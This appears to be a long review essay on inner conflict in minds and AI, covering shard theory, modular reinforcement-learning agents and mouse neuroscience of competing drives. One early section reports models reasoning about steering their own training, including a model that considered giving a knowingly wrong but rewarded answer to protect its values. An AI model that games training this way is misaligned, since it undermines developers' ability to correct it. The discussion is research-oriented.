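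Yudkowsky (2026) makes a claim about much more capable systems that partly resembles the maze result. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, he argues that the part of a current model that talks to users, and apologises when it has disobeyed them, does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on his government's reassurances with apparent sincerity and learned of the invasion only hours before it began.

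Shard theory can explain a split in behaviour between conversation and coding, because they are different contexts with different histories of reward. However, Yudkowsky bases his claim of a split on his own use of the models, and a split could have other causes. A model might have the same aims in both settings but be worse at pursuing them over a long coding task.

### Values that influence their own training

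So far, context-bound values have survived because training happened not to change them. Shard theory also makes the stronger claim that values can protect themselves by steering the learner away from experiences that would change them.

Udell gives the example of someone with an offer from a prestigious law school who worries that going there would make them more selfish. The career would pay well and serve many of their other goals, but it would also keep rewarding the selfish part of them, so they turn the offer down while their other values can still outweigh that part. Udell gives the same explanation for why many people avoid heroin. They know it would activate their reward circuits more strongly than almost anything else, and they avoid it because they can foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

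This kind of protection depends on reinforcement learning, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a learner chooses between two options and picks the first with probability p, which rises with a score z. In one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the average change in z per step is:

η × p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the rewards for the two options. At p = 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so training strengthens the first option some 250 times more slowly, even though the reward for it is the same. A learner that almost never tries heroin almost never receives the reward for it.

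Supervised learning differs because the data supplies the right answer. If the first option is the right answer, the usual loss changes z by η(1 − p) per step. This change is close to its maximum when p is 0.001, so training pushes hardest towards the answers the model avoids. A model learning to predict existing text therefore cannot protect a value by refusing to act against it.

Even in reinforcement learning, developers can limit this protection, because they choose the tasks and can make a model try options it would otherwise avoid. A language model training on coding problems cannot turn them down the way a student can turn down law school, although it can still influence which of its possible answers earn a reward.

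Some models now reason about this influence. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might affect later training, and that it seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training episode in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 considered giving an answer it believed was wrong but likely to be rewarded, so that training would not weaken its honesty. Anthropic has since developed a test of whether models guard their goals, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses.

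These observations make the bolder claim more plausible, since a model cannot deliberately steer its training without some idea of how training will change it. But they are no more evidence of a divided mind than of a unified one, because a model with a single consistent goal would have just as much reason to protect it. In the law-school example, some of the student's values work against another, and that conflict is the sign of division.

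Højmark and Newman suspect that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of elaborate attempts to work out how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, the model may have learned to think about training before it had any particular value to defend.

### What counts as a shard

Soon after Pope and Turner published shard theory, readers asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. Another reader pointed out that neural networks often learn to respond to context, and asked what the theory added to that. If every network that behaves differently in different situations has shards, we learn very little about a network by finding shards in it.

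One later proposal is an attempt to make the definition precise enough to turn into code. Pope and Turner's definition refers to similar past rewards, so the proposal groups together similar changes that reinforcement learning makes to the weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a set of directions and rebuilds each change by adding up a few of them. Each direction would then be a shard.

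The earlier example with the shared weight w shows what such a definition could measure. If all three weights are 1, training on the first value changes w, u₁ and u₂ in the proportions (1, 1, 0), and training on the second changes them in the proportions (1, 0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.5. It would be 0 if the two values shared no weights and 1 if they used the same weights in the same way. Researchers could then describe how separate two values are instead of arguing over whether a network has shards at all.

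The size of a set of directions is a serious practical problem. A set of 1,000 directions for the maze network would contain 3.5 billion numbers, a thousand times as many as the network itself. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would contain 7 trillion. Researchers could look at only some of the weights or compress the directions. Reinforcement learning also seems to make rather sparse changes to language models already trained on text, which would help.

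The proposal describes its definitions as somewhat arbitrary, and a direction found this way might reflect something other than values, such as a writing style or a skill. A researcher would still have to remove the direction from the weights and check that the model stopped favouring certain outcomes when the relevant cues were present, and only then.

### Older models of the mind

Some critics think little in shard theory is new. Models of the mind as a collection of competing parts are much older, and one reviewer wrote that almost all of the theory's true claims had appeared elsewhere, mainly in work on the brain as a predictor and on minds made of many agents. The reviewer also thought the new vocabulary made it harder for alignment researchers to find that work.

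The idea of bidding has a precedent in research on lampreys, which are jawless, eel-like fish. Regions of a lamprey's brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and send signals of varying strength to a structure called the striatum. Behaviours are off by default, and the striatum releases the one with the strongest signal.

This resemblance supports the general idea that brains choose between competing signals, and some supporters took it as independent confirmation. But the lamprey's regions are specialised for their behaviours, so they are not evidence for the claim that shards form from scratch out of whatever earned rewards.

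The theory's more distinctive claim is that a learner's history of rewards predicts which values it will have and when they will become active. Researchers can test this on artificial networks because they control the whole history. Turner has said that without shard theory he would not have tried the maze experiment or its interventions. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a source of experiments, even if most of its ideas about the mind are old.

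### Could one value take over?

Udell concluded from shard theory that if a developer gives an AI system some values that people share, along with many that they do not, the shared values might keep some influence as the system becomes more capable. Partial success at alignment would then be quite valuable. A reader asked what would stop the other values from displacing the shared ones.

Udell answered that nothing would, except the shared values' success in defending themselves. He pointed out that people usually keep a balance of many values. He expected that they would still do so if they had much more power over their own minds, but acknowledged that this is an open question.

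The human example gives this view only limited support, because people cannot easily edit their own values and they live among others of roughly equal power who reward cooperation and punish some kinds of single-mindedness. An AI system might face neither constraint. Udell himself thought that shards that negotiated perfectly would behave much like a single agent with one ranking of outcomes, so shard theory does not rule out a unified mind, even if training produces a divided one at first.

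A value can also lose influence without disappearing. If one value controls most of a model's actions, it can keep another from ever being rewarded, but training cannot directly remove the second value while its gate stays closed. In the small model, 90% of the second value would remain after 10,000 steps, and it could affect the model's actions again if its cue returned.

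## The view that limited computation causes inner conflict

Millidge's argument and shard theory both attribute inner conflict to what training does or fails to do. Some researchers instead attribute it to limits on how much a mind can compute. If no part of a mind can take everything into account, the best available design may contain parts that conflict, whether they have separate circuits or share weights.

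Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under realistic physiological limits, the best system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Conflict can therefore arise inside a collective even when selection acts only on the collective as a whole. This bears on an evolutionary puzzle, because people have long attributed many kinds of behaviour, in animals and in themselves, to internal conflict, yet natural selection would seem to favour an animal that made every decision in one seamless process.

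This result refutes the claim that a good designer would never allow inner conflict. It does not show that all, or even most, minds with limited computation have conflicting parts.

### Opposed parts with one purpose

A made-up example shows how limits can have this effect. An animal's hunger and thirst each lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The value of eating equals its hunger, the value of drinking equals its thirst, and it has time for only one. An animal that could compare the two needs would always satisfy the larger one and gain an average value of 2/3.

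Now suppose that no part of the brain can detect both needs. One part detects hunger and pushes the animal toward food, and another detects thirst and pushes it toward water. Each pushes harder the greater its need, and the stronger push wins. This animal makes exactly the same choices as the first. But its hunger part pushes toward food even when the animal is about to die of thirst, because that part has no information about thirst. On its own, the hunger part behaves as if its goal were eating, although the whole system serves survival.

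Under a tighter limit, where each part can send only a yes or a no, the disagreement becomes visible from outside. The best rule is asymmetric. The hunger part sends a yes when hunger is above 2/3, the thirst part sends a yes when thirst is above 1/3, and the animal drinks only if the thirst part alone sends a yes. The average value is 35/54, or about 0.648. A symmetric rule, with both thresholds at 1/2 and a coin toss to settle ties, averages only 0.625.

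Under the best rule, both parts signal at once in two cases out of nine, and the animal satisfies the smaller need one time in six. No other rule does better when each part can send only one yes or no, so an animal eating while its thirst is greater doesn't show that selection did a poor job.

### What counts as a conflict

The hunger part and the thirst part may be in conflict, or they may just divide the work. The philosopher David Spurrett takes up this problem in connection with genes in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*. He examines a suggestion by the biologists William Hamilton, Robert Trivers and David Haig that people feel torn partly because their genes have different interests. Each of a child's maternal genes has a one in two chance of being in a half-sister on the mother's side, so helping her favors the spread of those genes whenever she gains more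 than twice what the child loses. Helping her does nothing to spread the child's paternal genes.

AI systems have no parents with rival interests, so they might escape inner conflict if it came mainly from conflict between genes. But Spurrett rejects most of the inference from conflicting genes to a conflicted mind. Suppose that paternal genes favour more crying in infants, to get more from the mother, and maternal genes favour less. The baby ends up with some definite tendency to cry, and this need not involve any conflict within the baby. A conflict during the construction of a motivational system need not survive in the finished system. Conflicting gradients can likewise leave a network with one settled compromise.

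Spurrett counts parts of a mind as conflicting agents only if they have incompatible preferences about what the whole does and some way of acting on those preferences. Opposed processes often fail this test. For example, the body's separate sensors for too hot and too cold both serve a single interest in staying within a certain temperature range, so it would be a mistake to say that one of them wants the body to be cold. Habit and planning can also lead to different actions while serving the same interests, because habit is fast and takes little computation, while planning is slow and prevents some of habit's mistakes.

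The made-up animal is a borderline case of inner conflict. Its hunger part favours an action that rules out drinking, and it affects what the animal does. If a preference is whatever a part's behaviour consistently favours, this is a conflict. If a part must also be able to gain when the whole animal loses, it is not, since the hunger part exists only because it helps the animal survive. Livnat and Pippenger put "selfish" in quotation marks, and their result is easier to accept under the first, weaker definition.

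One practical way to tell these cases apart is to give the hunger part information about thirst and enough capacity to use it. If its push for food then weakens when thirst is severe, it had only lacked information. If it pushes as hard as before, it is much closer to an inner faction, and more computing power alone would not end the conflict.

### Attention, time and circuit size

Steve Byrnes, whose theory of reward circuits divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, has suggested that inner conflict can arise without specialised parts, because a future state of the world is too complicated to fit in anyone's head. People therefore form preferences about thoughts, each of which captures only some aspects of that future. The same prospect can then be attractive in one thought and unpleasant in another.

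Suppose someone is considering a job abroad. They value the move at +6 when they think about the work and at −5 when they think about the friends they would leave behind. If they considered both at once, they would value the move at +1 and go, but a mind that considers only one at a time may look for flats on Monday and draft a refusal on Tuesday. Byrnes thinks it is reasonable to describe the two preferences as conflicting subagents if such a mind also makes plans to achieve whatever it currently favours.

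The same circuits could produce both judgements, so shared weights would not prevent the conflict. More computation might prevent it, if the mind used it to consider both aspects together when making the decision. Using it to plan the move in more detail would only make the Monday plans more elaborate.

Time pressure can have a similar effect. *Compromising with Compulsion* considers contests in which a second's delay is harmful, such as fending off a predator. A mind under this pressure does best to identify the type of situation from a quick cue, commit to the best strategy for it, and keep to that strategy until the contest is over. Strategies for different contests may contradict each other, both in what the mind assumes and in what it does. The result would look very much like context-bound values, but caused by lack of time.

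The AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd has listed several pressures that might lead training to produce such parts in a neural network. One is the need for speed. Whether an animal should fight or flee may depend on how strong a predator is, and the animal may learn this too late to start planning. It can prepare both plans at once and use whichever turns out to be right.

A network with a fixed number of layers faces a strict form of this problem. Suppose each plan takes ten layers to compute, the network has twelve, and the deciding information arrives at the eleventh. The network must compute both plans side by side, because it cannot go back and run the right one. Kidd suggests testing this by revealing the deciding variable only to a network's last layer and looking for separate modules in earlier layers. Such modules might be only two calculations, however, and would become factions only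 if each pushed the output toward its own plan after the deciding information had arrived.

Another pressure is circuit size. If a network has to pursue several goals, training may find several small circuits with a way to switch between them more easily than one large circuit that handles everything. Kidd compares how much of the space of possible weights each solution takes up. Suppose four separate circuits need 100 weights each, a single circuit needs 1,000, and every one of these weights must fall in the right half of its range. A random network then contains the four small circuits with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ and the large one with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A random search would almost certainly find neither, but the small circuits fill a far larger share of the space, and Kidd suspects that gradient descent is more likely to find them.

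But sharing can also take fewer weights. If the four goals can all use one planning circuit of 80 weights, and each goal needs another 20 of its own, the total is 160 weights, far fewer than 400. So a preference for small circuits produces separate parts only if the goals need very different computations. If they mostly need the same planning, it produces one planner with several inputs.

Researchers can vary how separable a task is. A reader of Kidd's list sketched an example in which a network sees two sets of numbers, drawn around different averages, and must estimate the median of the combined set. If the averages are far apart, the answer is halfway between the largest number in the lower set and the smallest in the upper set, so the network can process the sets almost independently. As the averages move closer, it has to make more comparisons across the sets. Researchers could train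 networks with the averages at different distances and see when separate modules stop forming.

Kidd also considers goals that vary independently. If an animal always needs food but meets predators only in some places, separate systems for feeding and hiding may be easier to evolve than one system for both. With separate systems, a mutation that damages one leaves the other working. This advantage is weaker under gradient descent, which corrects every weight at once.

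Two other possibilities on the list involve several agents from the start. A system that has to predict groups of people may simulate them, and if those simulations also influence its own actions, it may behave like a committee. Engineers also get good results by setting processes against each other, as when one system searches for flaws in another's work, and training might produce similar arrangements inside a single network. Kidd describes the list as rough thoughts and considers it an open question whether even human brains contain subagents.

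### What a perfect mind would not need

Several needs do not require several agents if computation is free. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about decisions made for people with different aims. Call a policy efficient if no other policy would help one of them without hurting another. If they all agree on how likely each policy's outcomes are, an efficient policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Replace the people with hunger and thirst, and a perfect mind could serve both by maximising one number:

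U = a × U_food + b × U_water

The weights a and b stay the same throughout, so if the mind eats today and drinks tomorrow, it is only because its circumstances have changed. But the theorem assumes that the mind's parts share the same beliefs. Parts that cannot exchange all their information may disagree about what will happen, as Udell expected of shards with their own recognition circuits, and then a fixed sum need not be the best arrangement.

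*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) analyses groups of decision-makers, such as employees in a company, neurons in a brain or computers in a cluster, that can each process only so much information. The method finds the best performance each arrangement of these units can reach and assigns each unit a part of the problem to handle. For a wide range of goals and limits, specialised units with coordinators above them generally did better than other structures. This supports the idea that limits on processing favour separate parts, but those parts can all work for the same goal.

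Parts compete when each has its own information and its own stake in the result. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013) model the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among competing systems that handle different tasks. Each system has information about its own needs that the coordinator lacks. The best solution in the model is to cap what each system can get. The made-up animal also needs some such restraint. If its hunger part signalled all the time, the animal would always eat, and the average value of its choices would fall from 0.648 to 0.5, no better than choosing at random.

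*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models a network as a set of subagents and gives conditions under which every subagent strictly benefits from being part of the whole. This is impossible when there are only two outcomes, or when the whole averages the subagents' probabilities. It becomes possible with three or more outcomes if the whole multiplies the probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the subagent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Even then, some sets of subagents are too badly matched for any choice of weights to benefit them all.

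The difference between two and three outcomes is intuitive. For example, helpfulness and caution have more room for compromise when a model can give a partial answer. The mathematics shows what would hold such subagents together if real models contained them, but it does not show that real models do.

### One learner against four

Engineers can also deliberately build a divided agent and compare its performance with that of a unified one. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated animal that had to keep four internal levels, such as water and sugar, close to their targets.

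The animal lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. It saw the 3×3 block of squares around it and its own level of each resource. At each step it moved in one of four directions, and each level rose by the amount of the matching resource on the new square. All four levels also fell by 0.004 per step, so if the animal stayed where water was plentiful, its other levels would run down. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5, and each animal had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

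The unified agent had one network and one reward. At each step, the reward was the fall in a combined drive:

r = D(now) − D(next), where D = √(Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|⁴)

Here hᵢ is the current level of need i and hᵢ* is its target. The divided agent had four networks, and network i received a reward for its own need alone:

rᵢ = Dᵢ(now) − Dᵢ(next), where Dᵢ = √(|hᵢ* − hᵢ|⁴) = (hᵢ* − hᵢ)²

All four networks received the same input as the unified agent. Each estimated the value of every move, meaning the future reward expected after making it, and their agent took the move with the highest total across the four estimates. The four networks together had 1.09 million weights, the same number as the unified network. For both agents, Dulberg and colleagues set how much future rewards count to the value that worked best for the unified agent, which if anything favoured the unified agent.

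The four networks fit the idea of selfish agents quite well. In standard Q-learning, the method behind both agents, the value of a move includes the value of the best move that could follow it. Each of the four networks calculates this using the best following move for its own need, in effect assuming that the agent will make that move. Suppose the next step offers either food worth 10 to one network or water worth 10 to another, and rewards one step ahead count half. Both networks add 5 to their estimates, so the total includes 10, but the agent can take only one of the two, which adds 5.

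The first comparison concerned exploration. Learning agents usually need to make random moves early on, or they may settle for the first tolerable routine they find. The researchers reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 1% for both agents, over a period that ranged from a single step to 10,000 steps. The unified agent did better with longer periods. The length of the period hardly affected the divided agent, which did at least as well as the best unified agents even when the period was a single step.

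Dulberg and colleagues think this is because disagreement between the networks leads the agent to explore. When the food network outweighs the water network, the agent pursues a known food reward somewhere the water network alone would not have sent it, and the water network learns what is there.

For the second comparison, the researchers held one level at 20 from halfway through the animal's life, a value neither agent had encountered before. The divided agent, which had also stabilised sooner in the first half, kept its other three levels steady. The unified agent lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

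The reward formula probably explains part of this failure. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, so it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum inside the square root. If one other level is off by 1 and the remaining two are on target, correcting that error lowers the combined drive from √50,626 to √50,625, which gives the unified agent a reward of about 0.002. Before the change, the same correction gave a reward of 1. The divided agent's network for that need still receives 1, because its reward ignores the stuck level. The unified agent therefore had to learn from a signal about 450 times weaker. A unified agent whose drive was the sum of the four squared errors would avoid this problem and make the comparison fairer.

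*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a fuller study from the same project, ran simulations in various environments. Divided agents again explored without being made to. They also coped better when the environment changed, and coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. Supporting analysis linked these last two advantages to exploration and to more efficient representation of the task.

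Each added need multiplies the number of combinations an agent may face. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* notes that, in natural surroundings, the computational burden of standard learning methods grows exponentially with the number of things to keep track of. If each of four needs has ten distinguishable levels, a unified agent may face 10,000 combinations, while four learners that each track one need face 40 cases in all. The networks of Dulberg and colleagues received the levels of all four needs as input, so they did not get this saving automatically, but each could learn to ignore the three that did not affect its reward.

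Conflict between parts is an advantage in some conditions, but an agent can handle several needs without it. Dulberg and colleagues' unified agent reliably reached a range of targets in the unperturbed task. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with a single drive for two resources in a more lifelike simulation. The agent could walk, run, eat and rest, and it grew tired both from moving and from going without sleep. It learned to keep both resources in balance.

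Adding up the parts' preferences doesn't always settle their disagreements well either. In the toy model of *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, an agent that summed the pulls of its goals moved to a point where they balanced and stayed there, so the model has the agent follow only its strongest goal. Dulberg and colleagues' agent didn't get stuck this way, probably because its needs kept growing while it stood still and its networks had learned to account for later outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether animal brains convert different needs to a common scale before choosing.

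### Separate rewards or separate weights?

The divided agent differed from the unified one in two respects at once. It had four rewards instead of one, and it had four networks instead of one. The experiment cannot show which of these helped. Two other designs could:

| | One network | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | unified agent | four networks, outputs added, trained on the combined reward |
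| One reward per need | shared layers with four outputs | divided agent |

The design with shared layers and four outputs is more informative for AI systems because it keeps the weights shared. One way to build it is the hybrid reward architecture, which Harm van Seijen and others published in 2017 and which Dulberg and colleagues cite as a precedent. Each output learns from its own reward, while the shared layers receive the sum of all four gradients. Training on food can therefore help or hinder the output for water, which cannot happen in the divided agent.

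The explanations offered for the results are guesses, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from separate rewards, which a network can have without being divided into separate parts. Exploration comes from disagreement about which move is best, and four outputs with four rewards can disagree even if they share most of their weights. Combining the needs in one formula caused the weak signal after one level was stuck, so separate rewards would fix that too. More efficient representation is the advantage most likely to depend on separate weights, because a feature that one output ignores stays in the shared layers for the others.

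The remaining design shows how little separate weights might do without separate rewards. Let Q₁ to Q₄ be the outputs of the four networks and T the value that their sum should reach. The loss is ½(Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ − T)², and its gradient with respect to each output is the same:

∂L/∂Qᵢ = Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ − T

Every network gets the same correction, so the reward doesn't assign one to hunger and another to thirst. Differences in their starting weights might still make them specialise, but each would be as likely to end up with a mixture of needs as with a need of its own.

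## How separate human drives are

Dulberg and colleagues gave each need of their divided agent its own reward and its own network. Real animals are less divided. Hunger and thirst have different sensors and neurons, but an animal uses the same eyes and legs to find food and water. Most of the detailed evidence comes from mice, because researchers can switch chosen neurons on and off in them and watch what they do.

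### From hormones to eating

Hunger starts with hormones from outside the brain. Fat tissue releases leptin and the stomach releases ghrelin. When an animal goes without food, its leptin falls and its ghrelin rises. Both hormones act on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates the body's basic needs. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional account, in which these slow changes activate the neurons and the animal looks for food. In that account, eating then restores the hormone levels and quiets the neurons.

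Researchers can bypass the hormones. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 AgRP neurons with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The response grew with the number of neurons activated and the frequency and length of the stimulation. The mice needed no training, and the light made them eat rather than drink.

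The traditional account is incomplete. AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet for the whole meal, yet the mouse keeps eating. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the continued eating to neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that the neurons release and whose effect outlasts their activity.

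Hunger also changes how rewarding food is. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that helps animals learn which things are worth pursuing. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that activating AgRP neurons in mice increased dopamine release in response to food and decreased it in response to cocaine. The AgRP neurons don't connect directly to the dopamine neurons. They act through another part of the hypothalamus to reduce inhibition of the dopamine neurons, which received inhibitory signals about 0.6 times per second instead of 1.3.

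The extra dopamine affected how much the mice ate. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, the mice ate less over the next half-hour. Silencing the neurons between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference.

Hunger therefore has its own sensor but acts partly through a system that serves other rewards too. Bacharach and colleagues could not tell whether hunger affects a subset of dopamine neurons that respond only to food or changes how general-purpose dopamine neurons respond to the sight and smell of food.

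### Thirst, fear and company

Thirst has a separate sensor in the subfornical organ, where certain neurons become active when the body's fluids are too concentrated. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, used light to activate these neurons for ten seconds at a time. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill started choosing water again, and hungry mice often switched from food to water. The effect lasted at least ten seconds after the light went off. Each version of the experiment used only two mice, but the result matches the earlier experiment in which activating a different group of cells, the AgRP neurons, made sated mice eat.

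Hunger and thirst signals affect learning in similar ways. According to *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, mice avoided having their AgRP (hunger) neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Mice also learned avoidance when their thirst neurons were activated.

Pain and danger have their own pathways. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (Phua, Tan and colleagues, 2021) examines a relay station for pain signals. One group of neurons there runs to the hypothalamus and strongly suppresses eating, while a different group signals danger to the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

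The closest equivalent to attachment in this work is the desire for company. Asterisk describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the mouse to seek out others. Another laboratory traced mating to different neurons in the same region. Human attachment is usually to a particular parent, partner or child, so a circuit for wanting company could explain only part of it.

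Brain anatomy fits this picture of specialised drives. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more distinct types of neuron than the cortex. The cortex has many more neurons, but they are mostly repeats of the same types. Chen and Macosko propose that innate drives each need custom circuits, whereas general-purpose learning needs many copies of one design. They also cite case studies of people in whom stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. Such cases are rare, but they are some of the most direct evidence that people have specialised circuits for drives.

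Even so, no drive is completely separate from the rest. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* describes how hunger suppresses growth, reproduction and pain. According to *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*, neuropeptide Y increases hunger and reduces anxiety, which helps a starving animal look for food in dangerous places. It is a little like a shared weight, since a mutation that changed its effects could alter two drives at once.

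### When drives compete

Aristotle wondered whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and water. Richman and colleagues tested this in 15 mice. They deprived the mice of both food and water, held their heads still, and placed one spout for liquid food and one for water within equal reach. A certain smell signaled that the mouse could have either, and its first lick decided which it got. Each mouse made hundreds of these choices in a session.

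The mice chose the same thing many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate to keep the two level, or choose at random. The chance of switching was about 6% per choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices.

A mouse's probability of choosing water rose by about 0.85 between pure hunger and pure thirst. But its last choice predicted its next one better than its hunger and thirst did, and when the two needs were roughly balanced, it repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time.

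The researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in many parts of the brain. In the second before the smell arrived, about a fifth of these neurons carried information about what the mouse would choose next. Richman and colleagues model this as a single state that drifts around a landscape, like a ball that random knocks keep moving, with one hollow for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst change the landscape's shape, and eventually a knock sends the ball from one hollow to the other. The two drives have separate sensors, but they alternately control much of the same brain.

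Hunger often overrides other drives. Neuroscience News' *Hunger May Be More Motivating Than Thirst, Anxiety or Fear* reports experiments by Michael Krashes's group at the US National Institutes of Health. Mice that were both hungry and thirsty ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty. Hungry mice spent more time in a chamber that smelled of fox if there was food in it. Mice that had been kept alone normally preferred another mouse to food, but hunger shifted their preference towards the food.

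The group suggested that hunger may be at the top of a hierarchy of motivations, but its later work makes a fixed hierarchy less likely. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a sexually receptive female into a male's cage for 20 minutes. They tested 16 males in five conditions: well fed, without food for 18 hours, without food for 48 hours, and well fed with AgRP neurons activated either during the test or for 20 minutes beforehand.

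With food in the cage, hungrier males spent less time mating, and those whose AgRP neurons were active during the test spent the least. That last condition was artificial, because these neurons normally fall quiet once a mouse notices food. Without food in the cage, males spent about as much time mating however hungry they were. The female's presence also made males eat less in every condition, even after 48 hours without food. The males' behavior therefore depended on what was available as well as on how hungry they were.

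### More than one teaching signal

The brain could still learn from separate drives through a single reward signal. For a long time the leading candidate was dopamine, which many neurons release in proportion to the *reward prediction error*, the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. But *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) notes that even in the monkey experiments that established this idea in the 1990s, only 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way. Researchers have since found that dopamine neurons differ depending on which part of the brain they supply.

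Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, identified a second signal in the tail of the striatum. (The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions.) They call it the *action prediction error*, and it measures how unexpected an action was, whatever its result:

action prediction error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken

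Suppose a mouse hears a low tone and turns left. It expected a reward of 0.5 but gets none, so the reward prediction error is −0.5, which makes turning left less attractive. The predicted probability of turning left was 0.6, so the action prediction error is +0.4, which strengthens the habit of turning left at that tone. The two signals act in different parts of the striatum, so the same experience can make an action seem less worthwhile and also make it more habitual.

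The evidence for the second signal comes from mice that learned to turn left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when they turned, and rose less as their turns became more predictable. It jumped when a familiar turn followed an unfamiliar noise, but did not respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards. When the researchers artificially boosted it as the mice made a particular choice, the mice gradually came to favour that choice.

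In a simulation, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task because it repeated its early random choices. A learner with both action and reward prediction errors mastered it faster than one with only reward prediction errors. Mice seem to use the two signals in sequence. Interfering with the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

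The same region also responds to threats. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) let thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water. In some sessions, a moving object at the far end (the "monster") charged with a loud noise when a mouse came too close. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose sharply when the monster charged but did not respond to water. Dopamine in the region next to it responded mainly to water.

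The researchers then destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum in six mice. These mice fetched water normally when there was no monster. When the monster was present, they got the water much more often than six untreated mice did. They still hurried back to the shelter, so they had evidently noticed the monster.

Greenstreet and colleagues saw dopamine responses to both threat and movement in the same mice, and suggest that two groups of dopamine neurons may supply the region. They found no sign that mice disliked the stimulation that strengthened their habits, which counts against a single threat signal.

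The division between reward and threat is only partial. In a similar monster experiment, reported in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum* (2026), Green, Iyer and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum, where reward prediction errors are clearest. The mice became worse at both pursuing distant water and avoiding the monster. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, whether that was water or shelter.

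Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats reflected errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*).

The brain therefore has several teaching signals, but they do not match its drives one to one. Threat has something close to its own signal. Hunger and thirst both appear to use reward prediction errors, and the action prediction error can strengthen a habit whichever drive started it. Dulberg and colleagues' divided agent has one reward for each need, so its drives are more neatly separated than the brain's.

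### What the drives share

An animal's drives share one body, so there must be some way of selecting which drive controls it. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, do much of this selection. In the lamprey, as shard theory's supporters noted, separate brain regions compete for control and the striatum releases one behaviour at a time. The mammalian striatum contains two main types of neuron that often work against each other. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that mice without one type in the tail of the striatum avoided the monster less. Mice without the other type avoided it about as much as usual on the first day, but did not learn to get past it over the following days.

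Here, one group of neurons promotes retreat and another promotes going on, and together they control a single decision, much as an accelerator and a brake control a car's speed. This also looks like a small inner conflict, but such opposition between neurons is weak evidence of separate drives, even in a brain.

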